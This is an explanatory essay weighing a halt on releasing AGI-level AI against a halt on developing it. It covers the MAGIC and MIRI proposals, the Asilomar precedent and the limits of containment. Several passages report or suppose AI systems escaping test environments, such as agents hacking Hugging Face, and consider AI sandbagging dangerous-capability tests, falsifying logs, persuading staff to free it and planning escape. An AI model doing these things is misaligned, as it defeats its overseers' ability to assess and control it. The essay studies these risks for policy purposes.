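# Halting the deployment of AGI-level AI while research continues in containment

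## What would be halted and what would continue

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. One proposal for handling the danger would let them build and study such systems inside sealed research facilities, but forbid releasing one until researchers have shown that it is safe. The rule's effects would depend a good deal on how "release", "research" and "sealed" are defined, and people who discuss the proposal often use these words differently.

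The question became practical in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and people at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. Some models have also acted outside their test environments. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

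### From training to release

OpenAI published a good deal about the weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which makes that model a convenient example.

The developer first trains a network by feeding it vast amounts of text and other data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model, until it predicts the data well. In a later phase of training, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model can affect other computers while it is still being trained. Some of OpenAI's research runs could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, until the company paused them after the Hugging Face incident, according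 to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Testing overlaps with training because developers measure unfinished versions of their models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evidence that Astra might be able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, a level of ability the company calls Critical. That summer it also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer while staff tightened security.

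OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the launch, describes how the company's own employees began to use the model. It first went through new alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend and which could block its internal use. Use was restricted at first, then widened across the company, where the model served as a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision.

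On September 3 OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers would get it within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity functions, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had set out two days earlier.

A developer can go one stage further and publish a model's weights, which has not happened with Astra. OpenAI did this in 2025 with a smaller model called gpt-oss-120b. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

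A model's deployment can also stop short of general release. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review, and outside groups, including government bodies, tested it. The company then gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work and decided against general release, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains.

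### Where each halt would draw its line

Deployment means putting a system to use outside the research that built it, whether for the public or for selected customers. A deployment halt would let developers build and study AGI-level systems but not deploy them. If the halt had covered Astra, OpenAI could have trained and tested it through August but could not have opened it to customers on September 3. If it had covered Mythos Preview, Anthropic could not have given the model to its partners either, because they used it on their own software.

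Sharing a model with outside testers is a borderline case of deployment. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, does not count sharing a model with a third party as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under that definition, letting a government laboratory test a system for dangerous abilities would not be deployment.

A development halt forbids building AGI-level systems at all, so it has to apply before or during training. Nobody can test a system that does not exist yet, so the drafters need a substitute measure of capability, a problem that a deployment halt largely avoids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the amount of computation. It would prohibit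 training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs alone. It would also restrict research into better training methods, because a better method produces a stronger model from the same computation.

That ceiling is low. California's law only treats a model as "frontier" above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times higher, and Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120b took about five times as much computation as they would allow. They argue for caution because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and a ceiling set too high could be disastrous. They mainly want to prevent superintelligence, AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but they would stop earlier, before any AGI that could automate AI research, since such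 a system might quickly lead to superintelligence. People could keep using the AI they already have.

For a new AGI-level system, the two rules compare like this:

| Stage | Deployment halt | Development halt |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Continues, in containment | Stops |
| Testing | Continues, in containment | No new system to test |
| Internal use | Depends on the drafting | No new system to use |
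| Release to selected users | Stops | No new system to release |
| General release | Stops | No new system to release |
| Publication of weights | Stops | No weights to publish |

### Why internal use is the hard case

Internal use is a developer's use of its own unreleased system for real work, such as writing code or running AI research. Most of the literature calls this internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The report follows the International AI Safety Report, which counts internal deployment as one form of deployment. Under California's law, however, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a company that gives its strongest model to all its own engineers has not deployed it.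 Whether a ban on "deployment" covered internal use would therefore depend on which definition its drafters adopted.

The difference matters because models do a lot inside the companies. Kwon and Casper (2026) report in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research because refusals get in the way. An internal system may read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the developer's servers. By the time they wrote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. Outsiders also see much less of internal systems. A released product leads to complaints, press coverage and independent research, while a regulator may not even know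 that an internal system exists.

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview "quite broadly", often with wider access and less frequent human involvement than earlier models, according to a passage from the company's document quoted in the online post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. The 24-hour review missed the model's worst behaviour, which appeared only later, in monitored internal use, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out. So internal use exposes a company to a system's failures but also helps the company discover them.

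Studying an AGI-level system is hard to separate from using it, because the system's work is so often AI research. If the system writes the software for a test of its own honesty, that looks like study, which a deployment halt permits. If it then writes the training code for its successor, its access and containment are the same, but it is now doing the work of an employee. Allowing this second task would let a company run the system across its whole research programme indefinitely; *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that internal use can last for a model's entire lifetime. If the halt forbids the task, somebody has to decide, task by task, where study ends.

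Existing rules do not settle whether a system used only inside the company that built it counts as deployed. On Kwon and Casper's reading, the European Union's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for those that serve only scientific research. A US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, provided for enforcement only after external release. The US Commerce Department did restrict internal use in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two Anthropic models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Developers do not assume that internal use is safe, either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI's internal framework required safeguards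 for Astra before any customer had it.

### The disputed terms

An AGI-level system here means one that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual tasks. Google DeepMind's researchers, whom Stix and colleagues quote, also use "most cognitive tasks", while Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, requires human-level ability in all cognitive areas. The same model can meet the "most" definition but not the "all" definition, because it may outperform specialists at mathematics and still fail at something an office worker does without thinking.

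Whether a deployment halt would apply to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra depends on how AGI is defined. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI, though he left it to users to judge whether Astra qualifies. The company said that Astra "meaningfully approximates" AGI, as worded in Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). If Astra qualifies, an AGI-level system is already on sale, and a halt would have to begin by withdrawing or exempting it. On the stricter test, the halt might not yet apply to anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives no precise definition of AGI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), on the ground that his argument does not depend on one, but a regulator would need one.

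Containment means the technical, physical and organisational barriers that keep a system and its effects inside a research facility. One such barrier is a sandbox, an isolated computer environment designed to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) requires that the system not tamper with its surroundings without authorisation and that researchers' observations of it stay trustworthy. A system that never leaves its sandbox but gives researchers false logs therefore does not count as contained. The paper focuses on what the system itself might do, but a deployment halt must also guard against what people might do. A thief who copies the weights has the model, and a researcher who changes employer may take along the knowledge of how to build one. The term "leak" covers any of these failures, whether the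 system or a person causes it.

How strict containment should be is also an open question. Babcock and colleagues call a measure light if it is about as much trouble for developers as adopting a new piece of software, and heavy if it severely hinders their work. Limiting a system to answering a few multiple-choice questions is a heavy measure. It would stop the system from persuading people to release it, but would also make the system much harder to study. Depending on how strict the containment is, "research continues in containment" can therefore mean that nearly all of today's research continues, or only a small part of it.

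Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Legislators more often write about catastrophic risk, which has a far lower threshold. In California, the threshold is a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A system could exceed that many times over without threatening the species. Philosophers also disagree about whether extinction is a special kind of loss. Bostrom observes that extinction becomes a central concern if one counts all the future generations who might never exist. Each person's own risk of dying, from AI or from anything else, stands out if one counts only the interests of people now alive.

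An exit condition is the evidence that would end a halt and allow deployment. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on building superintelligence that would end only when most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). OpenAI applied a much smaller exit condition to itself when it restarted a large training run on August 28, 2026, which it had paused until its new safety and security requirements were in place. The company both wrote that condition and judged whether it had met it. Hastings-Woodhouse, who considers a single AGI project under US government control, would require the developers to present a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough) before each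 new stage, and would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse.

The debate has three broad camps. Supporters of a deployment halt would let contained research on AGI-level systems continue but forbid anyone to release one until the exit condition holds. Supporters of a development halt, which Scher and colleagues propose in a strict form, would stop people from building such systems anywhere, even in a sealed facility. The third camp would have developers keep releasing stronger systems in stages and with safeguards, much as OpenAI did with Astra.

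## The case for halting deployment while contained research goes on

A deployment halt would let researchers build an AGI-level system and learn how it behaves before the public can depend on it or misuse it. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), the technology investor Ian Hogarth imagined an "Island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where experts would try to build superintelligent AI. All other attempts would be illegal, and the developers could sell a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe.

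The argument for an arrangement of this kind has five premises:

1. Most of the catastrophic risk from an AGI-level system comes from wide release.
2. Containment holds well enough.
3. Research on the contained system makes it safer.
4. The risk that the halt removes is worth more than the benefits it delays.
5. Governments and developers can keep the halt going until the exit condition holds.

Someone who accepts all five premises has good reason to support the halt. None of the premises is obvious, and the case may fail if even one is false.

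### What has to be true

Wide release gives millions of people access to a system, including some who want to misuse it, and connects it to computers that its developer does not control. If most of the danger comes from release, a halt removes most of it. But some danger arises before release. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a thief could steal the weights of an unreleased model, or its developers could misuse it. The model might also copy itself to outside computers, manipulate the people overseeing it, or speed up AI research until nobody could follow what was happening. Mills reports that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack. Supporters of the halt can accept all this, as long as release would add much more danger than already exists in the laboratory.

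A halt can reduce risk even if containment is imperfect, as long as the chance of a leak stays small over the whole halt. Suppose that releasing a system today carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, that two years of contained research would cut this to 4%, and that a leak in the meantime would be catastrophic. Waiting is safer if the chance of a leak is 1% a year, which makes the total risk about 6%, but not if it is 4% a year, which makes the total about 11.5%.

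Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI describe their strongest models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. This casts doubt on the premise that research can be contained. However, some of OpenAI's research runs could reach the internet at the time of the Hugging Face hack, and Hogarth's Island would not allow such access.

The research also has to reduce the danger fast enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in which developers stop making AI more capable and work on safety. The model uses a monthly hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe in a given month, and a ceiling that the hazard must not exceed. For a given later stage of development, the shortest pause that works is:

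months of pause = ln(hazard at that stage ÷ ceiling) ÷ protection that lasts from each month of research

If the hazard would otherwise be four times the acceptable level, and each month of research lowers it by about 10%, the pause has to last 14 months. At 2% a month, it has to last almost six years, and if the research doesn't lower the hazard at all, no pause is long enough.

The model also requires the hazard to be below the ceiling on the first day of the pause, because the research only lowers it from there. A facility therefore cannot meet the ceiling by taking in a system that is too dangerous to hold and hoping to make it safer later. A deployment halt is also riskier than the pause in this model if developers keep making the contained system more capable, since the hazard could then rise while safety researchers try to lower it.

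A halt might make AI safer and still do more harm than good. An AGI-level system could help to cure diseases, and a halt would delay those cures. Hogarth, whose sister died of a brain tumour in 2015, understands the hope for such cures but still thinks the risks of continuing without proper governance are too high. To justify that judgement, supporters of a halt have to weigh how much it would reduce the chance of disaster against years of lost benefits. The exception is if they adopt a precautionary principle, which calls for action against serious possible harm before anyone has proved it.

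Finally, the halt has to last. Companies would have to keep paying for a system they could not sell, and rivals in other countries would have to hold back too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which sets out a global halt to advanced AI development, warns that the halt might have to last "years, decades, or centuries" before people had justified confidence in safety. A short pause could rely on most frontier development happening in the United States, but a long one would need worldwide enforcement. The tools for slowing AI development are not ready either. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build them in case a slowdown became necessary.

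### Why wait, and why keep building

Hastings-Woodhouse writes that "weights cannot be unreleased once they have been stolen or proliferated," whereas a government can end a delay. So if there is serious doubt about a system, supporters of the halt would rather wait too long than release it too early.

The argument that deployment is hard to reverse is strongest for published weights, which the developer cannot recall. If a system runs on its developer's own computers, as Astra does, the developer can switch off access but cannot undo what users have already done with the system, such as breaking into a hospital's network. A halt also does permanent harm when people die waiting for a cure that it delayed.

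The case for continuing the research is that safety researchers learn most from the real system. Before an AGI-level system exists, they have to work on weaker models and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can look for its actual failures, change its training and see whether the change worked. They may also be able to use it to speed up their work. In his timing model, for instance, Bostrom assumes a burst of safety progress soon after AGI becomes available. A development halt would give up that opportunity, which is the main reason to prefer a deployment halt if containment is good enough.

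A sealed facility cannot reproduce everything that happens after release. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that some of a model's abilities come to light only once a million people are using it. If that is true of AGI-level systems, contained research could make a system much safer and still miss an important failure that appears only in wide use. This possibility also gives supporters of a halt a reason to want it lifted gradually.

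### One facility for the world

Hausenloy and colleagues propose allowing advanced AI development in only one place in the world. States would create a consortium called MAGIC by treaty. The United States and China might lead it, but every country could join. Its researchers would work in one secure facility in a neutral place such as Singapore, or possibly in a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

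Outside MAGIC, member states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. The proposed ceiling is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which Scher and colleagues later also chose for a ban without an exempt facility. Members would have to keep lowering the ceiling as training methods improved. Cloud companies, which supply computing power to almost all AI developers, would have to block larger runs. Members would also monitor the supply of advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical images or detects fraud, could continue.

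Security inside would be tight. The computers would have no connection to outside networks, and the scientists would work in separate compartments, pass strict background checks and accept monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not take a similar AI job after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. However, Soviet spies worked inside the project, which weakens the example.

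MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for designs that people could understand and limit more easily. They would slowly move on to stronger abilities only after they had built a provably safe system with existing ones. If they could not prove that a system was safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. This is stricter than a halt on deployment alone, which would let them build an AGI-level system first and study how to make it safe afterwards. The stricter approach lowers the risk of a leak but gives up some of the advantage of working on a real AGI-level system.

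Members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results from narrow AI, such as new medical treatments, which MAGIC could give to every member at little cost after checking that they were safe. If general-purpose systems later proved safe enough, member states could deploy them and would have to divide the profits fairly, though the proposal has no formula for this. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise a conflict between sharing and security, and would let many countries join the ban while far fewer people took part in the most advanced research.

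A monopoly should make it easier to be patient. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, argues that a worldwide cap on computation would let MAGIC's researchers work without being drawn into a race. But the monopoly would hold enormous power. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes instead that most frontier computing be concentrated in a few facilities under an international organisation, while states keep the means to shut down dangerous work, including the organisation's own. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, rejects the sealed facility and would have several companies in several countries advance slowly, with everything but their model weights open to outside scrutiny, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

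Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to MAGIC. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and build a treaty on them. This route is possible, but it gives little reason to think the halt would last.

### One project for one country

The single US government project that Hastings-Woodhouse considers is a more limited arrangement. The report takes no position on whether the government should create one. It asks what would make such a project less dangerous, and recommends seven safety features:

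- Staff report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders quickly, and can contest decisions anonymously through a protected channel.
- Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run at once, though a longer pause needs approval from more senior people.
- A civilian-led board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, decides whether the project may train a larger model or use a new one internally.
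- One team audits the project's safety practices, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each major stage.
- An intelligence unit tracks rival countries' progress and prepares for crises such as the theft of model weights.
- A government laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI.
- The project decides in advance how much of its research AI systems may take over, and how people will oversee them.

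The board would vote on each model before and after the main phase of training, before internal use, and before the model got access to new data or computer systems. Each time, a supermajority would have to accept the developers' safety case. The board could permit internal use for some purposes and refuse it for others. That would at least make somebody responsible for deciding where study ends and ordinary use begins.

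The safety case is a demanding requirement. Hastings-Woodhouse compares it with the rule that a nuclear reactor's designer must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. In 2025 nobody knew how to make a full safety case for AI much more advanced than the models of the day, and the report concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. If the board applied its rules strictly, the project might go for years without training anything stronger, which would in practice be a halt in development even though it was nominally a research project.

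The design does not depend on a ban outside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might come close to one by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defence, to take up the computing resources needed for frontier training. Whether the law allows this is disputed, and it would not bind other countries. The report also proposes no scheme for sharing the benefits. The project would probably exist to help the United States reach AGI before its adversaries, although its leaders should be ready to abandon that goal for diplomacy if they could not reach AGI safely.

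The national project is easier to start than MAGIC because one government could do it alone, but it gives rival countries much less reason to stop. Within the United States, though, a single project could set one standard for pausing without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it.

### The precedent of recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a related problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus was known to cause tumours in mice. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect laboratory workers, and Berg did not put the DNA into the bacteria.

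On July 26, 1974, Berg and other leading scientists published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts, one type would have given bacteria a resistance gene that their species lacked. The other would have linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The letter also called for a meeting to discuss the hazards.

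About 140 people, most of them biologists, attended the meeting at Asilomar, California, on February 24–27, 1975. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they adopted two principles: scientists should treat containment as an essential part of an experiment's design, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into four levels, from minimal to high risk. Riskier work required stronger physical barriers, such as laboratories that kept air from flowing out, and the use of bacteria that could not survive in nature. Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. *Trust in Science* describes the outcome as a refinement and partial lifting of the original ban.

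The worst fears about recombinant DNA faded. In 1978 the US government's official journal published a report that found the hazard to the general public too small to be of practical consequence. Research expanded, partly because of better evidence, but also because industry was pressing for progress and the political climate became friendlier after 1979. By 1995 recombinant DNA dominated biology.

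Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for supporters of a deployment halt. Scientists agreed on containment, resumed their work and later relaxed the rules. But they first stopped the experiments themselves for seven months, so supporters of a development halt can claim part of the precedent too. The moratorium was also easier to arrange than an AI halt would be. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas states negotiated the treaty against biological weapons that took effect a month later. Most of the large commercial investment in biotechnology came after Asilomar, while AI companies already have customers, investors and rivals.

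The larger difference is that an AGI-level system might plan its escape. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories by accident, but a bacterium cannot study the building, persuade a technician to open a door or wait for a better opportunity. Scientists could also weaken their bacteria so that any that escaped would die, but the general problem-solving ability that makes an AGI-level system useful to researchers might also help it get out and keep running elsewhere.

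The ability to plan also undermines the rule that containment should match the estimated risk. An AI system, unlike a microbe, might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, a tactic that Hastings-Woodhouse discusses as sandbagging. Its low score would reduce the estimated risk, and researchers who followed the Asilomar rule would then give it weaker containment.

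## The case that contained research must stop as well

Supporters of a development halt think a deployment halt would come too late, because the system would already exist. The best-known version of their case is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. On this view, it makes little difference whether a company builds it to sell or a government laboratory builds it in containment.

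Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's proposed international agreement, begin with that thesis, but their case does not depend on it. They think a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough to stop, since nuclear regulators already take strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They also want to stop early. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, when the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

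### What the agreement would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. The main rules are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed techniques |
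| Training with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |
| Research on better general training methods or AI chips | Banned or monitored |
| Running existing models | Allowed |
| Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery | Allowed and encouraged |

Sixteen H100s, AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect small companies but hardly any individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and bring them under monitoring. Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models rather than training new ones, for instance by measuring the chips' power use or repeating some of the declared work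 elsewhere. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

These limits would not work for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take only 10<sup>22</sup> a little over four years from now, and somebody could train it in a week on sixteen unmonitored chips. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself.

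The agreement restricts research as well as computation. Governments would penalise people who did banned research, and the coalition could interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher describes verifying the research ban as one of the plan's weak points.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for ending it, including an alignment research field that has been solving its problems for years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development.

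### Could a facility hold such a system?

The most direct objection to contained research is that a sufficiently capable system would escape. A facility's designers can block only the escape routes they think of, and a much more intelligent system might find others. It might also persuade somebody to help. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2016 paper on containment with Babcock, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

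Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, tried to prove something similar mathematically, and a journal published their article in 2021. They start from a famous result by Alan Turing. Some computer programs finish their work and stop, while others run forever. Turing showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. The argument then goes like this:

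1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect harm-checker. It takes any program and any input, and always works out correctly whether running that program would harm people.
2. Choose any program, T, and any input for it.
3. Write a second program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something that harms people.
4. If T stops, the second program harms people. If T runs forever, the second program never reaches the harmful step.
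5. Give the second program to the harm-checker. If the answer is "harmful", T stops. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
6. The harm-checker can therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. So a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that it has at least one way of harming people. They define containment as a strategy that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy would require a perfect harm-checker, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

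The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular system will escape. The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every possible program, which still leaves room for a correct proof about one program. A program that prints "hello" and stops is plainly harmless, and engineers have proved much more useful things about software for scheduling trains. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge such proofs, but reply that the methods work only for very restricted programs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. They may well be right, but that is a judgement about how hard the checking would be, which the theorem does not settle.

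One of their own examples, the "busy beaver" problem, illustrates the difference. It asks which program of a given size writes the most symbols before it stops, and no program can solve it for every size. When they wrote, about 40 five-state programs remained unresolved. An online group of mathematicians and programmers settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

The proof's definition of containment is also stricter than a laboratory needs, because it counts blocking a harmless action as a failure. A laboratory can refuse to run anything it cannot show to be safe. It will then block many harmless actions, which wastes researchers' time but lets nothing out. The third step of the proof even relies on the assumption that a program running in isolation harms nobody.

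In practice, researchers can't learn anything from a completely isolated system. Somebody has to read its answers, and the theorem is a good reason to doubt that any program could screen every answer for danger. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the system and the facility. Yampolskiy's claim that control can never be complete doesn't settle that question either, because a deployment halt can tolerate a small chance of a leak.

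The objection is also much stronger for superintelligence than for an AGI-level system, which might be only about as clever as the people guarding it. A deployment halt could therefore cap how capable the contained system may become. Without a cap, a system that the researchers could contain at first might become too capable for them to hold.

### AI that does AI research

That could happen quickly if the contained system did the research. It might design a better training method, which the facility would use to train a successor that could do the same work faster. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A ban on release would not prevent it, since the chips, the researchers and the system are all inside the facility.

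AI already does a good deal of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Because a model can write most of the code while people make all the important decisions, the company has also tried to measure who leads the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any of it. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 30,000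 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

The 26% figure is less reliable than it appears. Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude itself judged how far AI had automated them. The figure also measures a share of tasks rather than of progress, and one good idea can matter more than a hundred routine experiments.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks, ending in October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks,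 and drops to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Even at the lower rate of 1.4 times the old pace, the facility would make seven years' worth of progress during a five-year halt. At twice the old pace, it would make ten. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

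Faster research could also make AI safer sooner, if enough of it were safety research. In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. The company calls these figures conservative because it classed work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. A sealed facility with no product to sell could choose a very different balance. If it kept Anthropic's balance, most of the added research would make the contained system more capable, and so harder to contain.

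Some developers share part of this worry. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the world must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI while nobody is in control. He would slow development through shared limits, whereas MIRI would stop it. They disagree partly about whether people can oversee research that AI does too fast for them to follow.

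A deployment halt could forbid the use of contained systems for AI research. This would answer the argument in principle but would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors can tell much more easily whether somebody is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. Training needs fast connections between large numbers of chips, while a model working on training methods may look to inspectors like a model doing any other task.

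This is a problem for MIRI's agreement too. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that the models then available were not capable enough for ordinary use to advance superintelligence much, so the agreement would let people keep running them. The 2026 figures make that judgement doubtful. An agreement signed now might have to restrict what companies do with their strongest existing models, and Scher and colleagues warn that such controls would be more invasive than a limit on training.

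### Theft, profit and second thoughts

People would also be constantly tempted to steal a finished system, even if it never tried to escape, because having the weights would spare them the whole cost of training. There would be no weights to steal if nobody built the system.

Once a system is finished, its owners would also be tempted to release it, because they have already paid to train it and a release would start to earn the money back. Good intentions may not be enough to resist this. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company's acceleration came while its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A government could also order a release if it feared that a rival was about to get ahead. The people in charge of a deployment halt, and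 everyone who replaced them, would have to resist such pressure for as long as the halt lasted.

Arms-control experts use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to build a forbidden weapon after deciding to break an agreement. If a country already has an AGI-level system in a sealed facility, its breakout time could be as short as the time it takes to connect the system to a network. If development had also been halted, the country would first have to train such a system, which takes thousands of chips and gives inspectors some chance to notice.

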